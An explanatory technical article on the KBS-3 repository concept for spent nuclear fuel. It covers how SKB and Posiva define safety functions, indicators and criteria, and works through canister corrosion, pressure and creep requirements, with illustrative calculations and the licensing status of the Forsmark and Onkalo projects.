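# Safety functions and safety function indicators in the KBS-3 disposal concept

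## The KBS-3 repository and what its barriers are for

KBS-3 is a method for disposing of spent nuclear fuel. An operator seals the fuel in copper canisters and buries each one, surrounded by bentonite clay, in water-saturated crystalline rock about 400 to 500 metres down. Sweden and Finland have committed to the method. The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB), owned by the country's nuclear power companies, has begun work on a repository at Forsmark, about 120 km north of Stockholm. Posiva, owned by the Finnish power producers TVO and Fortum, has built a repository named Onkalo beside the Olkiluoto nuclear power plant.

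### Why the fuel needs isolation

Spent fuel is hot and intensely radioactive when it leaves a reactor. Its heat and radioactivity decline slowly, and it stays highly radioactive for tens of thousands of years. Posiva estimates that its radioactivity takes about 100,000 years to fall to a level similar to that of the uranium ore it came from, according to the Lithuanian news article *Suomija ruošiasi tam, ko dar nepadarė nė viena pasaulio šalis* (tv3.lt). The comparison is only a rough marker, since ore is itself radioactive. Swedish regulations require SKB to evaluate safety for a million years after closure.

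KBS-3 is designed to work without guards, pumps or repairs, because nobody can promise them over such periods. *The barriers in the KBS-3 repository in Forsmark* (Birgersson, 2015), a summary that SKB prepared for the Swedish licensing process, describes the design principles. Depth isolates the fuel from changes in society and from most direct effects of climate at the surface. A site whose rock has no economic value gives later generations little reason to drill there. The barriers have to work passively, without anyone intervening or supplying matter or energy, and SKB makes them from naturally occurring materials that stay stable in the conditions at repository depth.

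### The parts, from the inside out

Spent fuel assemblies, which are bundles of fuel rods, sit in channels in an insert of nodular cast iron, a high-strength cast iron that bears the mechanical load. A copper shell five centimetres thick, sealed by welding, encloses the insert and resists corrosion. The finished canister is a cylinder about 4.8 metres long and 1.05 metres in diameter. SKB expects about 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel from the current Swedish nuclear programme, which would fill roughly 6,000 canisters with about two tonnes each.

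A buffer of compacted bentonite, made up of a ring and blocks, surrounds each canister. Bentonite is useful because it contains montmorillonite, a mineral that swells as it takes up water. Groundwater from the surrounding rock gradually wets the clay, which then expands into the gaps and irregularities around it and lets almost no water through. The buffer therefore reaches its working state only after installation. SKB has evaluated two commercial clays of different origin, MX-80 and Ibeco RWC, as examples of materials that meet its requirements, but the method does not require either one.

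The canisters stand in holes in the floors of long deposition tunnels. Once they are in place, builders fill the tunnels with more clay, called the backfill, and close them with plugs of steel-reinforced concrete. The backfill mostly serves the buffer. In its *Interim main report of the safety assessment SR-Can* (2004), SKB wanted the backfill to resist compression, so that the buffer below could not expand far up into the tunnel, and to conduct little water, so that the tunnel would not become an easy path for groundwater.

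The last barrier is the rock. At Forsmark it formed between 1.85 and 1.89 billion years ago, and the repository area lies inside a tectonic lens, a body of bedrock that early geological upheavals deformed less than its surroundings. Birgersson names the features that matter most for safety:

- few fractures carry water at repository depth;
- the groundwater there is free of oxygen, and its salt content suits the clay;
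- the area has no potential for metal ores or industrial minerals.

SKB plans to build its repository about 500 metres deep, with more than 60 kilometres of tunnels. The Finnish repository is smaller and shallower, with a depth of about 430 metres according to Finland's economy ministry (TEM, 2026). The planned quantity of fuel would fill about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

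### Containment first, retardation second

These barriers contribute to safety in two ways. Containment means keeping the radioactive material entirely inside the canister. Retardation means slowing its release and movement once a canister has failed. SKB ranks containment as the primary safety function of the repository and retardation as the secondary one. (Its 2004 report used the word "isolation" for much the same thing as containment.)

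Containment ranks first because an intact canister releases nothing, so the dose from it is zero however fast the groundwater moves and wherever people live in 50,000 years. Once a canister leaks, the dose calculation has to include both of those factors, as well as how quickly the fuel dissolves, how much the clay holds back, which fractures the water follows, and what people at the surface eat and drink. Each adds its own uncertainty. SKB's 2004 method follows the same order, first determining whether any canister fails and calculating the transport of radioactive substances and the resulting doses only if one does.

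The repository still needs retardation in case canisters leak. Birgersson accepts that nobody can ever fully describe the repository's initial state, its internal processes and the outside influences on it. With thousands of canisters and a timescale of a million years, a design that gave no protection after the first leak would depend entirely on getting all three right. SKB therefore wants the clay and the rock to delay and disperse any release, so that its consequences stay acceptable.

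Much of the barriers' contribution to containment comes from protecting one another. A canister can fail if corrosion penetrates the copper, if even pressure from all sides crushes it, or if the rock suddenly slips along a fracture that crosses the deposition hole. The buffer stops water from flowing past the copper and bringing corrosive substances with it, and it cushions the canister when the rock slips. The rock protects the buffer by keeping the groundwater's composition suitable. Water with too few dissolved calcium or sodium ions can make the clay disperse, and very salty or very alkaline water can damage it. The rock also protects the copper directly by keeping oxygen out and by containing little sulphide, the dissolved form of sulphur that attacks copper.

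The barriers can also harm one another. The swelling that seals the buffer squeezes the canister, adding to the pressure of the groundwater. Heat from the fuel could alter the surrounding clay if the canisters give off too much of it too close together. Engineers therefore cannot simply make each barrier as strong as possible. A denser buffer, for instance, blocks water better but transmits more of the force of a rock movement to the canister.

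During a future ice age, meltwater very poor in dissolved salts could penetrate hundreds of metres down to the repository and begin to erode the buffer around some canisters. If enough clay disappeared, groundwater would flow freely against the copper and deliver more sulphide to it, speeding up corrosion. This could happen even if the copper met every specification on the day of burial. In 2004 SKB listed erosion by dilute glacial water as a question it still had to evaluate further, and the sequence is a case for analysis, not a forecast. But it explains why neither company bases its safety argument on the canister alone. Jaakko Leino, director for nuclear waste at the Finnish radiation safety regulator STUK, makes the same point in the press release *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026), saying that safety depends on the canister,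 clay and rock together rather than on one structure or material.

### The limit on the whole repository

The regulators set their limits on what reaches people and the environment. In Sweden, the annual risk of harmful effects after closure must not exceed 10⁻⁶ for a representative person in the group at greatest risk. Finland limits the radiation dose to people and the release of radioactive substances into the environment.

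"Harmful effects" in the Swedish rule means cancer and hereditary effects. SKB converts the risk limit to a dose of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ sievert a year, around one percent of the natural background radiation in Sweden. Dividing the risk limit by this dose gives the conversion factor, roughly a 7% chance of harm per sievert.

Each company has to show in a safety case, a structured argument with its evidence, that its repository is safe enough for the stated use. For the Swedish limit, SKB calculates a risk contribution from each of a set of scenarios, which are alternative courses of events, and adds them up. In simplified form:

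risk = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × dose if it happens × 0.07 per sievert)

The total risk does not show how much each barrier contributes to safety. Two imaginary repositories, with invented numbers, illustrate this. In the first, the canisters have a 99% chance of staying tight for the whole period, but if they fail, the clay and rock hold back little and the dose is 7 × 10⁻⁴ sievert a year. In the second, the canisters are certain to leak, but the clay and rock hold back so much that the dose is only 7 × 10⁻⁶ sievert a year. Both have an annual risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the Swedish limit, but faster copper corrosion than expected would greatly increase the risk from the first and barely change the risk from the second.

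This is why SKB also gives each barrier its own safety functions, each with a quantity to measure or calculate and, where possible, a value that quantity should meet. SKB warned in 2004 that meeting all these values would not guarantee that the repository met the risk limit, and that a repository could well meet the limit while missing one or more of them. SKB treated a missed value as a reason for caution and perhaps further analysis, not as a failure of the repository.

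### The assessments, and where both projects stand

Work on the Swedish repository began at the end of the 1970s, and SKB developed the present way of judging it over a series of reports. In 2000 SKB set out indicators for judging whether the rock at a candidate site was suitable. The interim report of August 2004 on SR-Can ("SR" for safety report, "Can" for canister) extended the idea to the engineered barriers. SKB published it so that reviewers could examine the method before a licence application relied on it. The data from Forsmark, then one candidate site, were still too sparse to judge safety there. The SR-Can assessment followed in 2006, and the 2011 assessment, SR-Site, supported the application to build at Forsmark. The preliminary safety analysis report (PSAR) succeeded SR-Site. Its main volume on long-term safety is SKB's *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent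 nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022). Allan Hedin, a safety analyst at the company, said in an interview published by SKB (2023) that the new analysis included another decade of knowledge and reached the same main conclusion as SR-Site, that SKB can build a safe repository at Forsmark. SKB revised the main report in December 2025.

In Finland, Posiva applied for an operating licence on 30 December 2021, and STUK concluded on 4 August 2026 that the facility met the legal safety requirements. The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026, the first in the world for a spent fuel repository, according to Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). It covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium from the Olkiluoto and Loviisa plants. Before Posiva can bury any fuel, it must finish commissioning, and STUK must inspect the facility and confirm that all the conditions for safe operation are in place. In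 June the head of TVO, Philippe Bordarier, hoped for a start at the end of 2026 or, more likely, early in 2027, according to Tu.no's *Snart klar* (2026). Posiva gave no start date when the licence was granted. The licence also requires Posiva to send STUK an updated long-term safety justification within ten years. World Nuclear News puts the end of disposal in the 2120s, so the Finnish safety case will change while burial is under way.

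The Swedish government granted SKB a licence on 27 January 2022, on condition that the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) continue its step-by-step review of the project (SSM, *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*). An environmental permit in October 2024 allowed work above ground to begin. SKB broke ground at Forsmark on 15 January 2025 (ANS, *Sweden begins construction of spent fuel repository*). SKB expects to be ready for disposal in the 2030s and to complete the full repository in the 2080s.

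SKB submitted the PSAR in January 2025 and cannot start excavating the underground facility until the regulator, SSM, approves it. SKB estimated in *The review process* that the preparatory work on the surface would take up to two years from around the start of 2025, which leaves little slack if the review runs past the end of 2026. SSM was still reviewing the report in mid-2026, and there was no sign of a decision by late October. Approval would let SKB build the repository, but it would need further permits from SSM for trial operation, routine operation and finally sealing, with a more detailed safety analysis at each stage.

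## How safety functions, indicators and criteria are defined

A safety function is a role through which a barrier contributes to containment or retardation, either directly or by protecting another barrier. The copper shell, for example, has to keep corrosion from opening a path into the canister. A safety function indicator is a quantity that analysts can calculate to judge whether a barrier will still fulfil its function in, say, 100,000 years. For the copper shell's function, SKB uses the smallest thickness of copper left anywhere on the shell. The criterion is the value the indicator must meet for the function to count as upheld. In this example, the smallest thickness must be greater than zero.

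Few safety functions have a criterion as simple as this one, and even this criterion does not specify how thick the shell must be when it is made. A 2017 joint report by Posiva and SKB therefore places safety functions and criteria in a hierarchy that runs from the radiation limit down to manufacturing requirements.

### From the radiation limit to the workshop

The top level is the radiation protection principle, the duty to keep people and the environment safe, which the Swedish and Finnish limits put into practice. The regulators check this level by reviewing the company's safety case, because they cannot measure doses thousands of years ahead. For the construction licence at Olkiluoto, STUK reviewed Posiva's technical documents and carried out inspections, then gave the ministry its statement in February 2015.

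The main safety function is containment, with retardation in case containment fails. The company's own assessors make the first check by calculating how many canisters would fail and what would escape from them. They do this for the reference evolution, which is the expected course of events over up to a million years, and for scenarios that depart from it. The regulator then examines the calculations.

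The third level divides the main function among the barriers. This takes judgement about what could destroy a canister and which barrier would prevent it, so the analysts' main worry is that they have overlooked something. SKB addressed this at the start and end of the eleven-step method in its SR-Site main report, *Long-term safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2011). The analysts began with a catalogue of features, events and processes that could affect the repository, and defined the functions, indicators and criteria only in the fifth step. After calculating the risk, they checked that the processes they had left out were still negligible.

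At the fourth level, each barrier function has one or more performance targets, which is Posiva's name for criteria. A target must hold for the whole assessment period, so assessors check it with models that use laboratory results and site measurements as input.

Technical design requirements come below the performance targets and specify properties that someone must verify by the time the component is in place. No one will measure how hard the clay presses on a canister in 50,000 years, but a crew can weigh the clay before lowering it into the hole, so SKB sets a requirement on the buffer mass initially deposited. SKB's *Design premises for a KBS-3V repository* (2009) states that such requirements must leave a margin for deterioration, so that the barrier still meets the criterion much later.

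Design specifications, the lowest level, give manufacturers and drillers their dimensions, tolerances and materials. Because production and inspection are imperfect, these specifications usually need a further margin so that a component at the edge of its tolerance still meets the technical design requirement. SKB intended the 2009 report to justify each requirement, and a set of production reports on the canister, buffer, rock openings and other parts to show that the design met it.

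Quality controllers do the checking at these two lowest levels. In *Challenges in Developing the Basic Design of the KBS-3 System*, Andersson and Jalonen (2014) wrote that the two companies still had to decide, among other things, what to control, when, and whether the manufacturer, the customer or an independent body would do it. They also wrote that many of the requirements are unique to the repository, which limits how far the companies can borrow procedures from the rest of the nuclear industry. The rock needs its own procedures, and SKB's *Underground opening construction report* describes how crews are to build and inspect each kind of tunnel and hole.

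### SKB's terms and Posiva's

Both companies used a hierarchy before 2017, but with different terms. SKB's *Repository production report* starts from treaties, laws and regulations, derives the functions of the repository and its barriers, and then works out detailed "design premises". Posiva manages its requirements in a five-level system called VAHA. The table matches the two sets of terms as closely as possible.

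| Joint report of 2017 | SKB | Posiva's VAHA |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation protection principle | Laws and regulations, including the risk limit | Level 1: legal and stakeholder requirements |
| Main safety function | Primary function (containment) and secondary function (retardation) | No level of its own |
| Barrier safety function | Safety function | Level 2: safety functions of individual barriers |
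| Performance target | Safety function indicator criterion | Level 3: performance targets |
| Technical design requirement | Design premise | Level 4: design requirements |
| Design specification | Specification of the reference design | Level 5: design specifications |

The KBS-3H variant shows how the levels depend on one another. Its canisters lie end to end in horizontal drifts 100 to 300 metres long, whereas the standard method, KBS-3V, gives each canister its own vertical hole. Hagros, Pastina and colleagues explained in *Development of long-term safety requirements for an alternative design variant (KBS-3H)* that the level 1 requirements are identical for both designs, because they come from laws and regulations, and that the differences grow from one level to the next. Changing the geometry does not change the limit on harm, but it can require engineers to rewrite most of the specifications.

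The phrase "design basis" is used differently in Finnish and Swedish documents. Posiva used it in 2012 as the title for its whole set of requirements. In the Swedish regulations, a "design basis case" is a load or situation, such as a strong rock movement, from which SKB derives requirements.

The companies also divide the functions differently. SKB separates containment functions from retardation functions and ties most of the containment functions to a specific threat. The canister, for example, has separate functions for withstanding corrosion, even pressure from all sides, and rock shear. SKB also gives the fuel a retardation function because it dissolves slowly. Posiva's 2012 safety case has fewer, broader functions, such as the buffer's function of keeping conditions around the canister predictable and favourable. Posiva gave no function to the fuel, but it gave one to the closure (the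 fill and plugs in the access tunnels and shafts) and made isolation from people and the surface a function of the rock. SKB gets the same protection from depth and its choice of site, but treats it as a design principle.

SKB can derive a scenario almost directly from the loss of a safety function, whereas Posiva must use its more detailed performance targets to identify an equally specific threat.

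### What a met or missed criterion means

If any safety function indicator meets its criterion, analysts treat the function as upheld. If it does not, they have to analyse further and may conclude that the function still holds.

Many criteria mark the limit of what the evidence supports, and a barrier may still work beyond that limit. For example, laboratory tests might show that a clay seals well at every density down to a certain value, with no tests below it. Analysts would sensibly set the criterion at that value. A slightly less dense buffer may seal just as well, but the tests give no assurance of it.

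When a criterion is not met, a more detailed calculation may show that the safety function still holds. It may also show that the function has weakened or been lost, and the analysts must then work out how this affects the other barriers. If erosion exposes the copper canister to flowing groundwater, for example, the canister still has its full thickness at first, so the analysts must estimate how fast it will corrode. SKB turns such possibilities into scenarios.

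Some criteria are much stricter. Once the copper thickness reaches zero at any point, the shell no longer works as a corrosion barrier, and more detailed calculation cannot change that conclusion. Even then, the repository may stay within the risk limit if this happens to only a few canisters. SKB stated in 2009 that a repository need not withstand every load the assessment identifies over a million years, and that some damage to the barriers may well be compatible with the requirements.

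A company could abuse a rule like this by explaining away every missed criterion. The criteria have force because a miss must be analysed, so their value depends on whether the company publishes the analysis and whether the regulator can challenge it. A met criterion also deserves scrutiny, since it supports the function only as well as the tests behind the chosen value do. A repository could meet every criterion and still have a weakness in a function that has no criterion, or in one that nobody thought to define.

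### Indicators that have no criterion

For some functions the analysts know what to calculate but cannot name a value that separates adequate from inadequate. The groundwater's sulphide content is an example. When the clay no longer stops water from flowing past a canister, the loss of copper depends roughly on a product:

copper lost per year ∝ sulphide concentration × flow of water reaching the canister

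Doubling the sulphide concentration does not increase corrosion if half as much water reaches the canister. A fixed limit on sulphide would therefore be too strict for a canister in a nearly dry hole and too lenient for one beside a fracture that carries a lot of water. SKB prefers low sulphide concentrations and low water flow, and uses the full range of calculated values in the corrosion calculation.

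Functions for retardation often lack criteria for a similar reason. The more strongly the clay and rock hold back a radioactive substance, the lower the dose, with no threshold at which retardation starts to matter. Assessors can judge such a property only by calculating the dose with it. This makes the result harder to interpret quickly, because a reader cannot simply compare the indicator with a limit.

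### How these indicators differ from dose, risk and the SPIN indicators

Dose and risk describe the repository as a whole and depend on assumptions about how people will live, whereas a safety function indicator describes the state of one barrier. Indicators are therefore also useful for assessing the distant future. SSM considers a strict comparison with the risk limit no longer meaningful beyond 100,000 years. It recommends considering the calculated risk together with other evidence, including the state of the barrier functions and the concentrations of radioactive substances in the environment.

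Judging by risk alone can also make a necessary property look unimportant. SSM advises companies to derive requirements on the barriers from the scenarios that matter most for risk. In the 2006 assessment, SR-Can, those scenarios were rock movements and canister corrosion after the buffer had eroded. Pressure from all sides contributed nothing to the risk, because the canister in the assessed design was strong enough to withstand it. SKB nevertheless kept pressure among its design basis cases, because the groundwater pressure under a future ice sheet would probably act on all the canisters at about the same time, and many of them could fail together if the design were weaker.

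Other repository programmes use "indicator" differently. The European research project SPIN tested indicators by recalculating four assessments of repositories in crystalline rock, one each from Spain, Germany, Finland and Switzerland. *Testing of Safety and Performance Indicators (SPIN)* (Becker, Buhmann and colleagues, 2002) reserves the term "safety indicator" for a calculated quantity that describes the safety of the whole system and that assessors can compare with a reference value. Dose rate is the standard example.

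The project recommended two indicators in addition to dose, because the assumptions behind a dose calculation become less certain with time. Both use radiotoxicity, which is the activity of each radioactive substance multiplied by the dose a person would receive per unit of activity swallowed, summed over all the substances. The project preferred the concentration of radiotoxicity in the water people use for intermediate periods, and the flow of radiotoxicity out of the rock for late periods. It based the reference values for both on natural concentrations and flows, assuming that nature is generally radiologically safe.

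SPIN's "performance indicators" are closer to the quantities in KBS-3 because they show how individual parts of a repository work. But most of them measure the movement of radioactive material, such as how much leaves each compartment or how long it takes to pass through, so there is nothing to measure while every canister is intact. The KBS-3 indicators for containment, such as copper thickness, describe the barriers before anything escapes. SPIN's performance indicators also need no reference value, so they differ from Posiva's similarly named "performance target". In SR-Site, SKB used safety function indicators for the barriers and, separately, "alternative safety indicators" to complement dose and risk.

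### One chain from top to bottom: the heat of the fuel

The limit on buffer temperature connects all six levels. The repository relies mainly on containment to satisfy the radiation protection principle. Containment depends on the buffer, which has to keep its swelling clay mineral. Heat can change that mineral or harden the clay, so both companies require the buffer to stay below 100 °C.

Nobody can install a temperature. The engineers can control how much heat each canister gives off and how far apart the canisters stand, and these become technical design requirements. The relation between them is simple enough to write down:

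peak buffer temperature ≈ natural rock temperature + heat output per canister × (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the resistance to heat flow in the clay and any gaps, *b* is the warming of the rock by the canister itself, and *c* is the warming by neighbouring canisters, each at the time when the buffer is hottest. The rock's thermal conductivity affects *b* and *c*, and the canister spacing affects *c*.

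A hypothetical example shows how the requirements trade off against each other. Suppose the natural rock temperature is 12 °C, a canister gives off 1,500 watts when it goes into the ground, and the sum is 0.050 °C per watt. The buffer then peaks at 87 °C. If the holes are closer together, the neighbouring canisters' share rises. If this raises the sum to 0.058, the peak climbs to 99 °C, which leaves almost no margin for errors in the data. Reducing the heat to 1,350 watts at the new spacing lowers the peak to about 90 °C.

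Many combinations of canister heat and spacing meet the same temperature target, and the choice between them depends partly on cost. Hotter canisters need more tunnel because they must be spaced further apart, while cooler ones need fuel that has spent longer in interim storage, a different mix of assemblies in each canister, or more canisters. Rock that conducts heat poorly also needs wider spacing, which narrows the choice. SKB therefore lists thermally favourable conditions among those the deposition holes must provide, even though the temperature limit is there to protect the clay.

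The lowest level consists of loading plans for individual canisters and coordinates for individual holes. Staff can check the loading plans against records of each fuel assembly's time in the reactor and cooling time, and surveyors can measure the positions of the holes. Compliance with the 100 °C target is calculated from these data and from measurements of the rock. If the calculation gave 103 °C for a few canisters in poorly conducting rock, analysts would have to estimate how much of the clay mineral could change during the years above the limit, and whether that would impair the buffer's safety functions.

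### How each assessment changes the design and the criteria

A temperature limit that depends on the clay, and a spacing that depends on the rock, cannot come out of a single pass through the hierarchy. SKB describes a loop of six steps:

1. Choose a repository design with a given set of barrier properties.
2. Identify the safety functions that the system should fulfil over time.
3. Identify the external stresses that could threaten safety, such as ice sheets and earthquakes.
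4. Calculate how these stresses affect the chosen design.
5. Judge whether the properties are sufficient, or recommend improvements.
6. Derive new requirements, which lead to a modified design, and repeat.

The safety assessment essentially consists of steps 2 to 5. The engineers give the assessors the design. Setting the requirements, the sixth step, is formally outside the assessors' task, though SKB accepts that doing it properly takes their expertise.

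Work after SR-Can illustrates this loop. A stricter treatment of uncertainty raised the estimate of the buffer's highest swelling pressure, which is part of the load on the canister, from 13 to 15 megapascals. SKB also examined the effect of reducing the rock movement the canister could tolerate from 10 to 5 centimetres. About eight times as many canisters would be in unsuitable positions, and the calculated risk from rock movement would rise in proportion, assuming no stricter selection of holes. Builders might therefore have to reject more holes if the canister were weaker, or use a stronger canister if the clay were stiffer.

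New scientific knowledge can lead to changes in the criteria as well as the design. In 2000, SKB cautioned that some of its criteria for the rock might need adjusting if the repository concept changed or science or technology advanced. It also warned against using them to choose sites for other types of repository or in other geological settings. For the PSAR, the latest complete iteration, SKB updated its descriptions of the processes in the fuel, canister, clay and rock, along with the models and data.

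The reference design's compliance with the design premises is partly a result of how SKB wrote them. To decide how much margin a premise needed, SKB first asked whether the design assessed in SR-Can had been sufficient for safety. It made further analyses where that design had proved inadequate or poorly studied, and where copying it would have made the requirements too strict. The resulting premises shaped the reference design for SR-Site, and the production reports had to show that this design complied with them.

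Andersson and Jalonen considered iteration unavoidable. They pointed out that a safety assessment usually examines a few specific designs and seldom establishes whether others would also be safe. They also noted that it is easy to write rules that would ensure safety but that nobody could carry out or verify. SKB likewise described its 2009 premises as one technically reasonable balance among several that could give the same level of safety.

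This circularity does little harm to the claim that a repository meeting the requirements is safe, as long as the assessment of the original design was sound. The requirements then keep the builders close to something that analysts have already examined. But the circularity gives no reason to think any particular value is necessary, and a company under pressure to cut costs could use a later iteration to relax an inconvenient requirement. A mistake in a model used at every step would be harder to notice. If SKB underestimated how fast sulphide reaches the copper, the same error could make the old design look sufficient, set the requirement too low and let the new design pass. Repeating the process with the same model would not reveal the error, which could only be found through outside evidence such as new experiments, measurements in the rock or a reviewer's independent calculation.

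## The canister: criteria for corrosion, pressure and rock shear

The canister's three containment functions are to resist corrosion, isostatic pressure (equal from all sides) and rock shear. The cast iron insert, which carries the mechanical load, makes up most of the empty canister's weight. An insert for 12 fuel assemblies from a boiling water reactor weighs 13.7 tonnes with its lid, and one for four of the larger assemblies from a pressurised water reactor weighs 16.4 tonnes. The copper shell weighs 7.5 tonnes in both cases.

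Between SR-Site and the PSAR, SKB kept the corrosion criterion and changed the mechanical ones. The table compares the requirements at the time of SR-Site with those in SKB's *Fuel and canister process report, PSAR version* (2022).

| Function | SR-Site | PSAR |
|---|---|---|
| Resist corrosion | Copper thickness above zero | Unchanged |
| Withstand isostatic pressure | 45 megapascals | 50 megapascals; copper must also tolerate creep and have a low hydrogen content |
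| Withstand rock shear | 5 cm slip at 1 metre per second, in clay less dense than 2,050 kg per cubic metre | Same slip and speed, in clay with a strength below 4 megapascals; copper must also stay ductile and have a low hydrogen content |

### Corrosion: how fast the copper disappears

To check the corrosion criterion, analysts estimate how much copper could corrode away at the worst-affected spot in a million years. The first corrosion comes from oxygen in air trapped in the clay during construction. Minerals and microbes would use up much of this oxygen, but SKB assumes that all of it corrodes copper. Each oxygen molecule can turn four copper atoms into oxide. For example, the oxygen in one cubic metre of air could remove about 0.016 millimetres of copper if the attack spread evenly over the side of a canister. Uneven attack would go deeper in places, so SKB also uses a probabilistic model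 of pit depth.

Trapped oxygen runs out, but sulphide can keep arriving for as long as groundwater flows. It comes from the groundwater itself, from the mineral pyrite in the clay, and from microbes. In simplified form the reaction is:

2 Cu + HS⁻ + H⁺ → Cu₂S + H₂

Each sulphide ion therefore removes two copper atoms from the metal and leaves copper sulphide and hydrogen gas behind. If every ion that reaches the canister reacts, the depth of copper lost each year is:

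depth per year = (2 × c × Q × M) ÷ (ρ × A)

Here *c* is the sulphide concentration in moles per cubic metre, *Q* is the volume of water that reaches the copper each year, *M* is the mass of a mole of copper (0.0635 kg), *ρ* is the density of copper (about 8,960 kg per cubic metre), and *A* is the area of copper that corrodes.

As an illustration, suppose erosion has removed the clay beside part of a canister, exposing 0.8 square metres of copper in a band about half a metre high that reaches halfway round the canister. Each year 0.1 cubic metres of water reaches the copper, carrying 5 micromoles of sulphide per litre. This delivers 0.0005 moles of sulphide a year, which corrodes 0.001 moles of copper, to a depth of about 9 nanometres. At that rate 47 millimetres of copper would last about 5 million years.

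The same copper would corrode away within one million years only if the product of sulphide concentration and water flow were about five times larger. That could happen in a hole with an unusually large flow, or with sulphide at 26 micromoles per litre. If intact clay cut the sulphide delivery to the equivalent of one litre of water a year, the same patch would lose less than a tenth of a millimetre in a million years.

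The corroded area matters as much as the sulphide. In the example, corrosion would have removed about 340 kilograms of copper, less than 5% of the shell, by the time it broke through the patch. The average thickness would barely change, so SKB uses the smallest thickness as the indicator.

SKB leaves the speed of the chemical reaction out of these calculations. For sulphide from groundwater and pyrite, it calculates how much the water and clay can transport. For sulphide from microbes, it sets an upper bound from the supply of nutrients. This is cautious about the total amount of copper lost, because copper can react only with sulphide that reaches it. The calculated corrosion depth will still be wrong if the value of *A* is wrong, because halving the area doubles the depth.

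SKB therefore has to show separately that the corrosion would not concentrate on small spots. One possible mechanism is micro-galvanic corrosion, in which neighbouring patches of the metal act like the two poles of a battery. SKB considers this possible only where sulphide arrives at a very high rate per square metre. Another is stress corrosion cracking, the growth of cracks in metal under tension in a corrosive environment. SKB assesses this by comparing the calculated arrival rate of sulphide with the arrival rates at which cracks appeared in laboratory experiments.

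A crack through the shell would violate the criterion because no copper would remain along it, but the formula cannot predict cracks. In practice, the laboratory thresholds for cracking serve as additional criteria, although SKB does not list them among the canister's indicators. These thresholds are reliable only if short experiments can reveal cracking that might take centuries to start.

SKB neglects chloride-assisted corrosion as long as the acidity and salt content of the groundwater would keep dissolved copper below 10⁻⁶ moles per kilogram. It also excludes corrosion by water itself on thermodynamic grounds, although some experimenters have claimed that copper corrodes in pure, oxygen-free water.

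### Pressure: water, clay and ice

The copper shell could not carry the pressure alone. In a thin cylinder, the stress around the wall is roughly the outside pressure times the radius, divided by the wall thickness. At 50 megapascals, a copper shell 5 centimetres thick with a radius of about half a metre would have a stress of around 500 megapascals, but soft copper starts to deform permanently at well below 100. The insert therefore has to support the shell. SKB specifies that the insert be made of a grade of nodular cast iron with a nominal tensile strength of 400 megapascals, and its thick walls keep the stress in it much lower.

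The load on the canister is the sum of the groundwater pressure and the swelling pressure of the clay. Groundwater fills the pores of the clay and presses on the copper with the weight of the water above it, about 5 megapascals at a depth of 500 metres. Werme (2011), in *SR-97*, put the normal load at 14 megapascals, 7 from water and 7 from clay, for an earlier SKB assessment, and noted that the insert must also withstand a higher water pressure. A water pressure of 7 megapascals corresponds to a depth of about 700 metres, so that calculation allowed for a deeper repository than the one SKB now plans.

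An ice sheet would raise the water pressure much further. The rock bears the direct weight of the ice, but meltwater at the base of the ice can carry up to the full weight and pass it on to the groundwater below. For SR-Site, SKB required the canister to withstand 45 megapascals, the sum of the highest swelling pressure and the highest groundwater pressure. The swelling pressure could reach 15 megapascals, which leaves 30 for the water. Splitting that figure by the depth of the repository gives:

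15 (clay) + 5 (water at 500 metres) + 25 (ice) = 45 megapascals

The ice term corresponds to an ice sheet about 2.8 kilometres thick. With the same clay and depth, the PSAR's limit of 50 megapascals would allow about 550 metres more ice.

After evaluating the design and manufacturing procedures, SKB concluded that the canisters it deposits will withstand 50 megapascals. It then also used this figure, originally calculated as a sum, as a limit on the load that the clay and rock may impose. The clay cannot be too dense, for example, because denser clay exerts a higher swelling pressure on the canister.

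The margin between the load on the canister and the 50-megapascal criterion depends on the climate. Without ice, the load in this calculation is about 20 megapascals, which leaves a margin of about 30. Under 2.8 kilometres of ice, the load is 45 megapascals and the margin falls to 5. The canister may withstand more than 50 megapascals, but SKB does not count any extra strength and treats a canister as failed once the load exceeds the design value.

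In practice, the pressure on the canister is also not perfectly even. The clay takes up water faster on some sides than others, and a deposition hole may not be quite straight, so the canister can bend like a beam while the buffer is still wetting. SKB included these uneven loads in its design analysis.

The newest tests concern a steel insert that SKB is studying as a replacement for cast iron. Hedin, Alvestav and colleagues (2025), in *Post-closure safety evaluation of a carbon steel KBS-3 canister insert*, calculated that canisters with this insert would withstand 50 megapascals, using both deterministic analyses, with fixed inputs, and probabilistic ones, with varying inputs. They then checked the modelling against isostatic pressure tests. This is stronger evidence than a calculation alone, because a faulty structural model would probably have mispredicted the test results. But a pressure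 test cannot show how the copper behaves under load for thousands of years.

### Creep and hydrogen in the copper

Under a constant load, copper keeps deforming slowly for years, a process called creep. The pressure pushes the shell inwards until it rests on the insert. This does no harm if the copper can stretch without cracking. SKB specifies copper with 30 to 100 parts per million of phosphorus, which helps it creep without cracking, and less than 5 parts per million of oxygen.

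*Uniaxial and Multiaxial Creep Testing of Copper* (Auerkari, Holmstrom and colleagues, 2003) describes creep tests for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, SSM's predecessor. The team loaded notched pieces of copper because a notch produces stress in several directions at once, as would occur near the edges and welds of a real canister. They chose the loads using earlier tests on bars pulled in one direction and computer calculations of the notched shape. They ran tests at 150 °C and a stress of 46 megapascals for 7,900 and 10,300 hours, or about 11 and 14 months, and interrupted testing to look for creep damage.

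The test was hotter than the repository, where the buffer must stay below 100 °C, and therefore more severe, because copper creeps faster at higher temperatures. Analysts still have to extrapolate from months to the thousands of years for which an ice sheet might press on the canister. The test copper also contained 60 parts per million of oxygen, at least twelve times the amount SKB permits, although its 79 parts per million of phosphorus was within SKB's specified range.

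Oxygen in the copper matters because hydrogen that enters the metal can react with oxide particles to form water and open small cavities, which make the copper brittle. SKB neglects this reaction because its copper contains so little oxygen and welding under an inert gas keeps extra oxide out of the weld. Hydrogen may also make copper brittle in other ways, and SKB added hydrogen embrittlement of the copper to its list of processes for the PSAR.

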